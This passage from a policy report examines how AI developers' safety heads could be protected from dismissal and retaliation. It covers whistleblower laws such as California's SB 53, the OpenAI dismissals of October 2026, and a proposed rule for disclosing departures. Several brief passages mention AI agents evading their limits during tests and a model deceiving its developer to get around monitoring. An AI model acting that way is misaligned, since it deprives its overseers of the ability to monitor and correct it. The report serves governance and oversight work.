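|---|---|---|
| Dismissal after a warning | What did the company do about the warning? | Directors or regulators interview the person and consider delaying any release the warning covered |
| Resignation with a specific claim | Which records would settle it? | Commission an independent audit of the claim |
| Long vacancy | Who can delay a launch in the meantime? | Examine launches more closely until someone takes the post |
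| Downgraded post | Who now checks the people who build the models? | Ask the board to show that bad news still reaches it |
| Move to a rival | Are other senior researchers leaving as often? | Look for further departures from the same team |
| Routine exit | Who takes over, and when? | Do nothing more if the answer is satisfactory |

A customer or journalist can ask questions and compare the answers with what former staff say. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also use their formal powers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for rigorous outside assessment of developers' safety and security, cites press coverage of Leike's resignation.

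The observer should revise the probability again after an audit. Suppose a stated disagreement has raised it to 65 percent and the auditor finds nothing wrong. If the audit catches 70 percent of serious problems and never raises a false alarm, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is 0.3, and the probability falls to 36 percent. That is still well above the original 20 percent, so the observer would have reason to examine the developer's next release more closely than usual.

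## Protecting safety heads from removal and retaliation

An executive who dislikes a safety head's findings can dismiss the person, abolish the post, deny the team computing time, or make clear that bonuses depend on the next launch. Banks, privacy offices and government agencies have rules against most of these tactics. AI developers have publicly adopted few such rules, and the laws that cover AI staff mostly protect people who report lawbreaking or a potential catastrophe. A safety head who warns about a smaller danger, is overruled and then loses the job may have no legal claim.

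### Board consent and fixed terms

The simplest protection is to take the power of dismissal away from the chief executive. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, a bank may not remove its head of risk "without prior approval of the management body in its supervisory function", meaning the directors who oversee the executives. The directive does not limit the directors' reasons, which could include finding the officer difficult to work with, so the rule works only if they question the proposed dismissal. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee had a similar power but relied on the chief executive's view of the chief risk officer.

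Executives can also get rid of a safety head without dismissing them. When OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, it gave the team's leader a new title, so a rule that covered only dismissal would not have applied. A consent rule should also cover reassigning the safety head, abolishing the post and changing its reporting line. Executives could still make the job so unpleasant that the safety head resigns, but directors can make this harder to hide by interviewing every departing safety head alone.

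A fixed term protects a safety head from sudden dismissal. EU institutions appoint data protection officers, who check that the institutions handle personal data lawfully, for renewable terms of three to five years. An institution can dismiss its officer early only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside regulator, consents. AI developers have no such regulator, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could be given the power to approve or block a safety head's early dismissal.

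Executives can get around a fixed term by waiting for it to end. An officer who hopes for a second term also has a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment. A single longer term would remove that incentive.

Fixed terms would also make a safety head's early departure stronger evidence of a serious safety problem. Suppose they cut the yearly chance of an early departure from 25 to 10 percent at developers without such a problem, and from 50 to 30 percent at developers with one. An early departure would then be three times as likely at a developer with a problem as at one without, up from twice as likely. If the probability of a problem was 20 percent beforehand, an early departure would raise it to 43 percent, compared with 33 percent without fixed terms.

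### Limits on the reasons for dismissal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires many companies to have a data protection officer and forbids them to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. The company also may not tell the officer how to do the job, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The GDPR doesn't require a board to approve a dismissal, but an officer who is dismissed for giving unwelcome advice can go to court.

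The weakness is that a company can give another reason for a dismissal. Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, less than six months after appointing her, and said it was outsourcing the work. German law goes further than the GDPR and allows companies to dismiss these officers only for just cause, such as serious misconduct. A reorganisation does not qualify. Leistritz argued that this was stricter than EU law permitted. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may have such laws, as long as the laws do not force companies to keep officers who lack the necessary skills or fail to do the job properly.

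A second German case, X-FAB Dresden, concerned an officer who also chaired the works council, the body that represents employees. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that officers have a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how the company processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then upheld the officer's removal.

The two rulings are compatible because an officer who only checks others' decisions can have strong protection, while one who also makes the decisions under review can lose the post for that reason. Applied to AI, the test in X-FAB would probably disqualify a chief science officer from also serving as the independent check on the company's models, even if that person were very hard to dismiss.

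### Notice and written reasons

US inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The president can remove those appointed by a president, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice. Since 2022, the notice has had to include "detailed and case-specific reasons". Congress also required notice before a president suspends an inspector general, because suspension would otherwise be an easy way around the removal rule.

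A month's written notice, with reasons, helps protect a safety head from being removed quickly and quietly. It gives the safety head time to finish a report and the overseers time to object. Giving a false reason is also riskier in writing than in conversation.

In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. He did not give the 30 days' notice that the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the removals broke the law, but she did not reinstate them, partly because the president could have given notice and removed them again 30 days later.

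The case shows that a notice rule does little when breaking it has no consequences. Notice can still be useful, since earlier presidents generally gave it and Congress sometimes pressed them for better reasons. A private company could write a stronger rule than Congress did, because an employment contract can attach consequences to a breach. For example, a dismissal could take effect only 30 days after the board received written reasons, and the safety head could keep full pay and access to the directors until then. Access to the company's systems is harder to protect. A company that honestly suspects someone of stealing secrets can't leave that person logged in for a month, so the contract would need a security exception, which executives could abuse.

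### Pay, budgets and private meetings

Executives can influence a safety head for years without threatening dismissal, most easily through pay. EU banking law requires banks to pay their control staff for meeting their own function's goals, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". Inspectors general may not accept cash bonuses at all. A developer could follow these rules and still grant shares whose value depends on successful launches. Shares that the safety head forfeits on dismissal are worse, because each grant increases what they would lose. A company could solve this by paying a fixed salary, or by letting the shares vest in full if it removes the safety head without proven misconduct.

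A protected budget prevents a company from keeping its safety head but leaving them without staff to run tests. Under US law, if an inspector general thinks the president's proposed budget would substantially inhibit the office's work, the budget sent to Congress has to include the inspector general's comments saying so. A safety head could similarly attach comments to the budget sent to the board. At an AI developer, the budget has to include chips as well as money, and the company has to deliver them on time. Fortune reported that OpenAI never delivered the computing power it had promised its Superalignment team. Executives can also leave the budget untouched but move the best testers to another team.

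Private access to the board is meant to stop managers from softening bad news before it reaches the directors. If the safety head has to request a meeting, the request looks like an accusation, so regularly scheduled meetings work better. When an inspector general reports an especially serious problem to the head of an agency, the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments but not withhold it. A developer could adopt the same rule for sending serious safety reports to its board. Executives could still brief the directors first and describe the safety head as an alarmist, and part-time directors may find that easier to believe than a technical report.

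### Whom AI staff may tell

If the board will not listen, a safety head may want to tell a regulator. Whistleblower laws matter when the safety head reports the danger and the company punishes them for it. Being overruled is not retaliation, and no whistleblower law prevents it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important law for AI staff because most large American developers have their headquarters there. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law has two tiers of protection. It protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself, but it protects reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only when they come from "covered employees", whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

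A safety head is almost certainly a covered employee, but an engineer who discovers a flaw while building a product may not be. Under the definition reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called the definition of a covered employee quite narrow and criticised the law for lacking a proper set of remedies. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

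Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. According to the text published by FindLaw, covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside safety researchers. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law.

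Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Anonymity helps a safety head less than it helps junior staff, because a safety head may be one of three people who have seen a particular test result and so is easier to identify.

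SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In the hypothetical release decision from the first section, the possible losses of $10.5 billion would meet that threshold if they were mostly property damage. The law also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but does not specify whether a 5 percent chance is enough.

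New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that Fisher Phillips' *New Laws for New York Employers in the New Year* described as watering it down. The act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A safety head in New York may therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco. Under the New York labour law, workers must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

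The EU's general Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who reasonably suspect that a breach has happened or is likely to happen, and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules can count as a breach. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, so an overruled safety head could often argue that a reckless release would break the law. That is harder to argue if the company followed its usual process and reached a different conclusion from the safety head.

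The United States has no general federal law protecting AI staff who warn of dangers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. Both versions would also stop companies from requiring staff to agree in advance to private arbitration of disputes. Neither had become law by late August.

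| Law | What a protected report must concern | Does it cover an overruled safety head if the company broke no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| New York labour law | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | An actual or likely breach of the AI Act | Only if they reasonably believed there was a breach |
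| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law by late August 2026) | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Yes |

Events at OpenAI show why the gap matters. According to a letter from House Democrats, reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If the two employees had taken their warning to a federal agency and lost their jobs, they would have had to show that they reasonably feared a catastrophe under SB 53, or that OpenAI had broken a law. The break-in that followed was serious, but nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

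An employee also has to show that the punishment was a response to the report. OpenAI dismissed the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that the dismissal was unrelated and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, according to Sayidali and colleagues. SB 53 helps employees by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But concerns like Beiermeister's probably fall short of a catastrophic risk, so a person in her position might not benefit from this rule.

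Anthropic's staff gained one more protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. A safety head who believes that a company has misled investors about a model's dangers could use the Act, but not one who thinks that a fully disclosed risk is too large.

### Anthropic's reporting policy

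Anthropic has a written policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting staff who report them from retaliation. Under the February 2026 version, reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), complaints about the RSO go to another leader, and the board receives quarterly updates. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, examined what appears to be an earlier version and noted that it was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Separate, unpublished policies covered other kinds of misconduct. AIWI also found that outside research partners seemed able to use the channel. This is unusual, and it helps because an outside tester may notice a breach first.

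Sending reports to the RSO makes sense for ordinary breaches, such as a skipped required test, because the RSO understands the rules and can get the test done. It works badly when the report concerns a decision that the RSO approved. For example, an employee who says that the tests before a release were inadequate is indirectly criticizing the RSO, who accepted them. Such reports should go to a director or a trustee.

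Quarterly updates are also slow compared with releases. OpenAI released Astra 28 days after the first worrying tests. At that pace, Anthropic's directors could learn of a complaint about a model two months after customers started using it.

A larger limit is that the policy deals only with noncompliance. When Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a judgement about risks and benefits, it reduced the number of decisions that could break the rules. An employee who thinks the company weighed the risks badly is disagreeing with a decision that the policy allows. The RSO has the same difficulty. If the chief executive pressed the RSO to approve a release, the default channel would lead back to the RSO, who would have to bypass the chief executive and complain to the board.

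### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company, and often from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose choice Sayidali and colleagues describe, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million in vested equity.

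After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from the promise. Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat alone could keep people quiet. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in a public letter that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns.

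Protecting safety heads while they are employed is not enough if the company can still punish them after they leave. A developer can easily fix this by promising never to make earned pay depend on silence. In October 2024 Anthropic added a partial version of this promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns. The change does not give former staff a right to reveal trade secrets, and most current disputes about what safety researchers may say concern confidential information.

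### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. All three had also been posting about the dangers of AI. In September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026)).

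A week later the three published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, as a letter to the company's safety bodies. They denied leaking a story about Astra to the technology publication The Information, and said they had not knowingly gone beyond their jobs in talking to outsiders. They wrote that the rules for the investigation "were being developed in real time". Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had checked with his managers throughout. Wang still had access to an executive's inbox from earlier recruiting work, and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She accidentally opened a sensitive email, and said she told the executive within minutes.

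Korbak said that OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal only verbally. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. In a statement to NPR, OpenAI said that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of it (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

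Later in the month, Constantin reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspicion that the researchers had leaked model designs. They say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

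Both sides have a reasonable case. A description of how a model works can be worth billions to a rival, and a developer that can't keep secrets can't keep dangerous information secret either. The Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had recent cause to worry. Disappearing messages are also a poor way to handle sensitive work, because the company can't check what its staff said and the staff can't prove that they said nothing improper.

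But OpenAI had given METR and Redwood access to internal records about the break-in, and such an investigation depends on employees talking frankly to the investigators. If the limits are unclear and employees can be fired for crossing them, their safest course is to tell outsiders as little as possible. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, but it did not. In November it named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. It is harder to find out whether employees will speak as freely to those assessors.

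Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether the three broke serious rules, OpenAI used minor breaches to remove critics, or some of each happened. The underlying problem, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, is that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

SB 53 would probably not settle the matter. METR and Redwood are not on its list of those employees may report to, so the law does not protect what the researchers told them. The law might help the researchers if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them partly for warning managers about a catastrophic risk, but none of them has published such a warning.

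Several of the protections used elsewhere would have helped both sides. Written reasons would have given the researchers something specific to answer. A reviewer bound to secrecy, such as Zico Kolter's Safety and Security Committee, could have examined the phone evidence before the dismissals without exposing any designs. A short list of approved outside contacts, topics and messaging tools, which the researchers had also in effect asked for, would have made the limits clear to everyone.

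Korbak said he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety. A safety head whose job is secure can defend the staff below, but can also dismiss them, so testers and investigators need some protection of their own.

### Poor officers who stay

The main objection to all these rules is that they protect bad officers as well as good ones. Silicon Valley Bank's managers may have been right that their chief risk officer was unqualified, and Palvia's study of national banks suggests that supervisors often push out managers who deserve it. A safety head with a five-year term and a friendly board could block useful models, or approve dangerous ones, with little fear of losing the job.

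The invented release decision allows a rough estimate of when protecting safety heads is worthwhile. At a 5 percent chance of disaster, release has an expected loss of $525 million and waiting costs $200 million, so a good safety head who wins a delay saves $325 million. At a 1 percent chance, the expected loss from release is only $105 million, so an overcautious safety head who wins the same delay wastes $95 million. If protection kept only these two kinds of safety head in their posts, it would be worthwhile as long as more than about 23 percent of them were good. But an incompetent safety head may miss a real danger that a competent replacement would have caught, which costs $325 million. If all the bad safety heads were of this kind, more than half of those kept in their posts would have to be good for protection to be worthwhile.

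Incompetence is therefore a stronger reason for allowing removal than excessive caution. Most of the working models already allow removal for incompetence. EU banks can dismiss a head of risk if the directors agree, and the Court of Justice ruled out laws that would keep an unqualified data protection officer in place. These rules slow a dismissal and require executives to justify it to someone else. They might delay the dismissal of an incompetent safety head by a month, and the board can have another expert check any release in the meantime.

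Strong protection against removal makes the choice of safety head more important, because a bad appointment takes longer to correct. A developer could reduce that risk with a six-month trial period before the full protections begin, provided the board, not the executives, decides whether the person has passed.

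## Rules for disclosing departures and vacancies

An AI developer can usually lose its head of safety, and leave the post empty for months, without having to tell the public or a regulator. Companies listed in the United States must announce when certain senior people leave, but heads of safety are rarely among them. Banks and airlines face stricter rules, which AI regulators could copy.

### What listed companies must report

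The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires listed companies to report important events on a public form called *Form 8-K*. Under item 5.02 of the form, a company has four business days to report the departure of a director, the chief executive, the president, or the head of finance, accounting or operations. It must also report the departure of any other "named executive officer", meaning an executive whose pay it had to publish in its latest filing on the subject. Named executive officers are generally the chief executive, the head of finance and the three other best-paid executives.

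A list based on rank and pay misses many people who control risk. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data on large US banks, the chief risk officer was one of the five best-paid executives only 21 percent of the time, so most of those banks could have lost theirs without having to file anything. Item 5.02 also does not require a company to report that a post is still empty.

The SEC has closed some of the easier ways around the rule. According to its guidance on the form (SEC, 2017), the four days start when somebody gives notice of a decision to leave, even orally, but not when they only discuss leaving. If a company takes away an officer's duties but lets them keep the title, it must report a termination. According to staff guidance reproduced by the accounting firm PwC, when a company dismisses an executive with a notice period, the four days start when it tells the executive, not on their last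 day of work.

Before 2004, companies had five business days to report some events and 15 calendar days to report others. The SEC's 2004 *Final Rule* set the present deadline, after a proposal for two business days drew complaints. The SEC argued that delay gives insiders time to misuse what they know. Under the rule, a company that reports a departure late also loses access for 12 months to a short form for selling new securities, which gives it a financial reason to report on time.

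How much a company must explain depends on who leaves. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows about the disagreement, the company must describe the disagreement it believes caused the resignation. It must also file any letter the director wrote about leaving, show the director its account, and file any reply within two business days of receiving it. When an officer leaves, the company has to disclose only the departure and its date.

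The difference is likely because shareholders elect directors to supervise the executives and need to know if a director left because the executives would not listen. An officer works for the company, and the board can ask why the officer is leaving. A safety head is also an employee, but part of the job resembles a director's because both check the executives' decisions.

Even the rule for directors is open to interpretation. In 2006 the investor Tom Perkins resigned from the board of Hewlett-Packard over how the company had investigated leaks from its directors. Hewlett-Packard announced his resignation without giving the reason because it considered the dispute to be with the board's chair, not the company. The SEC decided in 2007 that the company should have disclosed the disagreement. An AI developer could similarly describe a dispute over test results as a personal conflict.

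Item 4.01 of the SEC's Form 8-K covers changes of outside auditor. The company must report whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any important disagreements about the accounts over roughly the past two years. It must also ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's description, and file that letter publicly. A company that dismisses a difficult auditor therefore can't make its own version the only public one. Safety heads need a similar right of reply, since AI developers also have reason to play down their safety heads' findings.

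### Which departures Anthropic would have to report

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so Form 8-K now applies to it. Its October prospectus names Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president, and the company would have to report either's departure. But item 5.02 of the form does not cover the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, who holds that post, is also Anthropic's chief science officer, and his departure would require a filing only if he is one of the executives whose pay the company had to publish.

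Even then, Kaplan could probably give up the RSO post without a filing. Under the SEC guidance, the duty to file applies to the position that the company's latest pay disclosure lists for the officer. If that is chief science officer, Kaplan could hand the safety work to someone else and keep that position, and Anthropic would have nothing to report. Anthropic's only known change of RSO, in October 2024, was a reassignment of this kind. The leaders of its individual safety teams are even less likely to be on the list.

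The rule would have more effect if a director resigned. Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell sit on the board's safety and risk committee. If either resigned over Anthropic's plan to release a model he considered too dangerous, the company would have to describe the disagreement within four business days and publish any resignation letter. Serving as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not make someone a director, so a trustee could resign for the same reason without triggering item 5.02.

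A prospectus must also warn investors about the main risks to the business, which for a company that depends on a few experts usually include losing them. But a general warning that people may leave does not tell investors when an important person has left. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* imagined a risk warning that the company could not guarantee its products would not cause civilisation to collapse. Mowshowitz found that the real prospectus mentioned threats to human survival only briefly and treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary business risks.

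Mowshowitz also concluded that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. If so, Kaplan's departure would also matter to investors because he is one of the seven founders. Anthropic can voluntarily report any event under item 8.01 of the form, and it could promise to report every change of RSO.

Most other developers have even fewer duties. OpenAI was still private in early December 2026 and did not have to file these reports. Alphabet has to report changes among its own directors and top officers, but not a departure from Google DeepMind's safety councils. Even a wholly owned subsidiary that files its own reports is exempt from item 5.02. The SEC added that exemption in 2004 after one commenter asked for it. Microsoft and Meta file these reports, but item 5.02 would apply to their safety leaders only if they ranked among the best-paid executives of these very large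 companies. DeepSeek is a private Chinese company, so the rule does not apply to it.

### Notice rules for banks and airlines

Under the Basel Committee's guidelines, a bank that removes its chief risk officer should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor, who has access to the bank's records. The guidelines are not binding and set no deadline. They also refer to removal, so a bank could argue that they do not cover a resignation, even one it had encouraged.

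At Silicon Valley Bank, this principle would have required an announcement in the spring of 2022, when managers removed the chief risk officer. Bank supervisors could then have asked who would do the job while the post was vacant. Instead, the bank disclosed the dates of the vacancy in a filing more than ten months later.

British rules are more precise. A bank must notify its regulators within seven business days after a senior manager, such as the chief risk officer, leaves the post, and must give the reason. It must tell them sooner if it dismissed the person or the person resigned while under investigation. A public register shows who holds each senior post and who held it before, so anyone can notice a change. Someone without the regulators' approval can normally fill in for up to 12 weeks during a temporary or unforeseen absence. In 2025 the regulators proposed letting a stand-in continue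 past this limit while they considered an application made within the 12 weeks.

US airlines must fill certain posts to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, lists these posts in its *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*: directors of safety, operations and maintenance, a chief pilot and a chief inspector. The agency checks candidates' experience against their résumés and references. Federal regulations in the eCFR also require an airline to set out each person's duties and authority in its manual, and to notify the FAA within 10 days of any change or vacancy. An older FAA notice advised airlines to state which post was empty and how they would fill it.

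| Rule | Who is covered | Deadline | Who learns of the exit | Who learns the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, item 5.02 | Directors | 4 business days | The public | The public, if there was a disagreement |
| Form 8-K, item 5.02 | Top and best-paid officers | 4 business days | The public | Nobody |
| Form 8-K, item 4.01 | Outside auditors | 4 business days | The public | The public, if there was a disagreement |
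| Basel guidelines | CROs whom a bank removes | None | The public | The supervisor |
| British bank rules | Senior managers, including CROs | 7 business days | Regulators, then the public through a register | Regulators |
| US aviation rules | Five posts, including director of safety | 10 days | The FAA | Nobody |

The aviation rule is the only one in the table that requires notice of a vacancy itself. It is also the easiest to apply to AI because it first requires the company to name the person in charge, and a regulator that never knew who the safety head was can't notice that the person has left.

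### What AI laws require

No major AI law seems to require a developer to announce that its safety head has left. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they organise the work internally, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic would probably have to do this if it abolished the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, because its framework gives that officer specific powers, but it would not have to if a new person took the post.

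The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required each developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but not to announce when those people left. Later negotiations brought the act closer to SB 53.

Under the EU's code of practice, developers should describe in their frameworks how they divide responsibility for severe risks. The European Commission's AI Office receives these frameworks in full, so it should know which posts exist at each company that follows the code. But the code does not require a separate notice when someone leaves one of these posts, and the published summary of a framework need not name anyone.

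Congress has not required AI companies to disclose when their head of safety leaves, and neither version of the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do so.

### A specimen rule

The rule below combines the most useful parts of these models. It would apply to developers that already have to publish safety frameworks. The regulator could be the AI Office in Europe or a state or federal agency in the United States.

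| Part | What the rule would require | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| Posts covered | The developer names one person who leads its assessment of severe dangers, and the leader of each team that tests for a danger in its framework. Titles do not matter. | Aviation, Basel |
| Events covered | Resignation, dismissal, reassignment, loss of the main duties, a new reporting line, or abolition of the post | SEC guidance |
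| Deadline | The developer notifies the regulator within four business days. For the top post, it also publishes the person's name, dates of service and kind of exit, and the name of the stand-in. | Form 8-K |
| Vacancy limit | A stand-in takes over at once. If the top post has no permanent holder after 12 weeks, the developer publishes its plan for filling it, and the board must approve each major release in writing until it does. | British bank rules, aviation |
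| Exit interview | Within ten business days, the regulator offers the leaver a private interview, which no confidentiality agreement can restrict. The developer gives its own reasons in writing. | Basel |
| Right of reply | The leaver sees the public notice before it appears and may answer in up to 500 words. The developer publishes the answer within two business days, leaving out only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The regulator settles disputes about cuts. | Form 8-K |

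The rule is less strict for leaders of single teams than for the safety head. The developer would have to report team leaders' departures to the regulator but not publish them, because a company may have half a dozen such teams and change them often for ordinary reasons. The regulator could publish the yearly total of these departures for each developer.

Compliance would be cheap. The SEC's 2004 estimates imply that an ordinary Form 8-K takes about four hours of staff time and $375 in outside legal fees. Even if a safety notice cost 50 times as much, the expense would be trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips. The vacancy limit could cost more, since a developer might have to delay a release while its directors studied the evidence. Such delays are partly the purpose of the limit, but they also give a developer a reason to appoint a weak candidate just before the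 deadline. The regulator should therefore be able to ask about the candidate's experience, as the FAA does.

### Heidecke's departure under the rule

Wired reported on Friday 10 July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as OpenAI's head of safety systems. Almost five months later, the public still did not know whether he had left by choice. If he had given notice on the day of the report, the rule would have required OpenAI to publish, by Thursday 16 July, his dates of service, whether he had resigned, and that Saachi Jain was standing in for him. OpenAI would also have had to report that the safety teams now answered to the new vice-president of research and safety.

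The regulator would have offered Heidecke an interview by 24 July. It could have asked whether he had decided to leave before or after he heard about the reorganisation, whether he had objected to it, and whether any current model worried him. It could also have asked whether his staff had known that OpenAI's test agents were evading their limits in May and June. The interview would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, but about two weeks before OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical and about six weeks before the model's release.

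The 12 weeks would have ended on 2 October. By early December OpenAI had apparently still not announced a permanent successor, so its board would have had to approve every major release in the previous two months. If Jain already had the job permanently, OpenAI could have avoided this with a one-sentence notice.

If Heidecke left for purely personal reasons, the regulator would have learned that under the rule, with very little burden on OpenAI. If he left because he thought safety staff were losing their independence, an official would have heard it while the decision on Astra was still open. He might also have declined the interview, leaving the regulator with only OpenAI's account.

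### Objections to the rule

Some safety heads leave for private reasons, such as an illness, a divorce or a sick parent. The public notice would therefore list a departure only as a resignation, a dismissal or a move within the company, and the leaver could choose whether to explain more. A dismissal is more embarrassing to publish, but people who take a post with this much responsibility for public safety can reasonably expect to lose some privacy, as the senior managers of British banks already do.

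Companies will also worry about defamation. If a developer publicly calls its safety head incompetent, the safety head may sue, and if the safety head accuses an executive of hiding test results, the executive may sue. Keeping accusations out of the company's notice would avoid many of these cases. The law could also protect statements to the regulator and published replies, unless the author knew they were false. Form 8-K is a useful precedent because it requires a company to describe the disagreement that it *believes* caused a director to leave, but not to prove who was right.

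AI developers may comply with a disclosure rule by having their lawyers write statements that satisfy it but reveal nothing. Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures*, which examined filings from 2016 to 2018, noted that the amount of detail about executives' departures "varies greatly". Some companies have reported that a director resigned by letter but have not attached the letter.

If a developer explains a departure vaguely, for example by citing "new opportunities", the regulator can ask it specific questions in private. It can ask whether the person objected in writing to a release during the past six months, or asked for staff or computing time and didn't receive it. A false answer would be risky because the person who left may contradict it in the interview. Even a vague public notice would include dates, which researchers need to test whether departures predict trouble.

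Investors might overreact to the notices. In the invented example used earlier to explain likelihood ratios, 30 out of 100 developers lose their safety head in a year, and only 10 of those 30 have a serious unaddressed safety problem. Anyone who sold shares after every notice, assuming it signaled such a problem, would be wrong two-thirds of the time.

Keeping a departure secret would not prevent investors from worrying, because the news often leaks anyway and they then have to guess at the details. A routine notice that names a successor should alarm them less than a leak. Their worry may also be justified, as it was when independent directors left unexpectedly. The specimen rule would not stop developers from paying unhappy safety heads to stay, but a regulator could reduce that problem by interviewing safety heads every year as well as when they leave.

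Developers could also try to escape the rule by changing titles or dividing the job. The SEC's approach covers the simplest case, because removing someone's duties counts as a departure even if they keep the title. Dividing the job, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness work, is harder to prevent. The rule would require each developer to name one person with overall responsibility, whose exit would count however the work was divided. A company might name a figurehead, but the people doing the real work could say so in the interviews.

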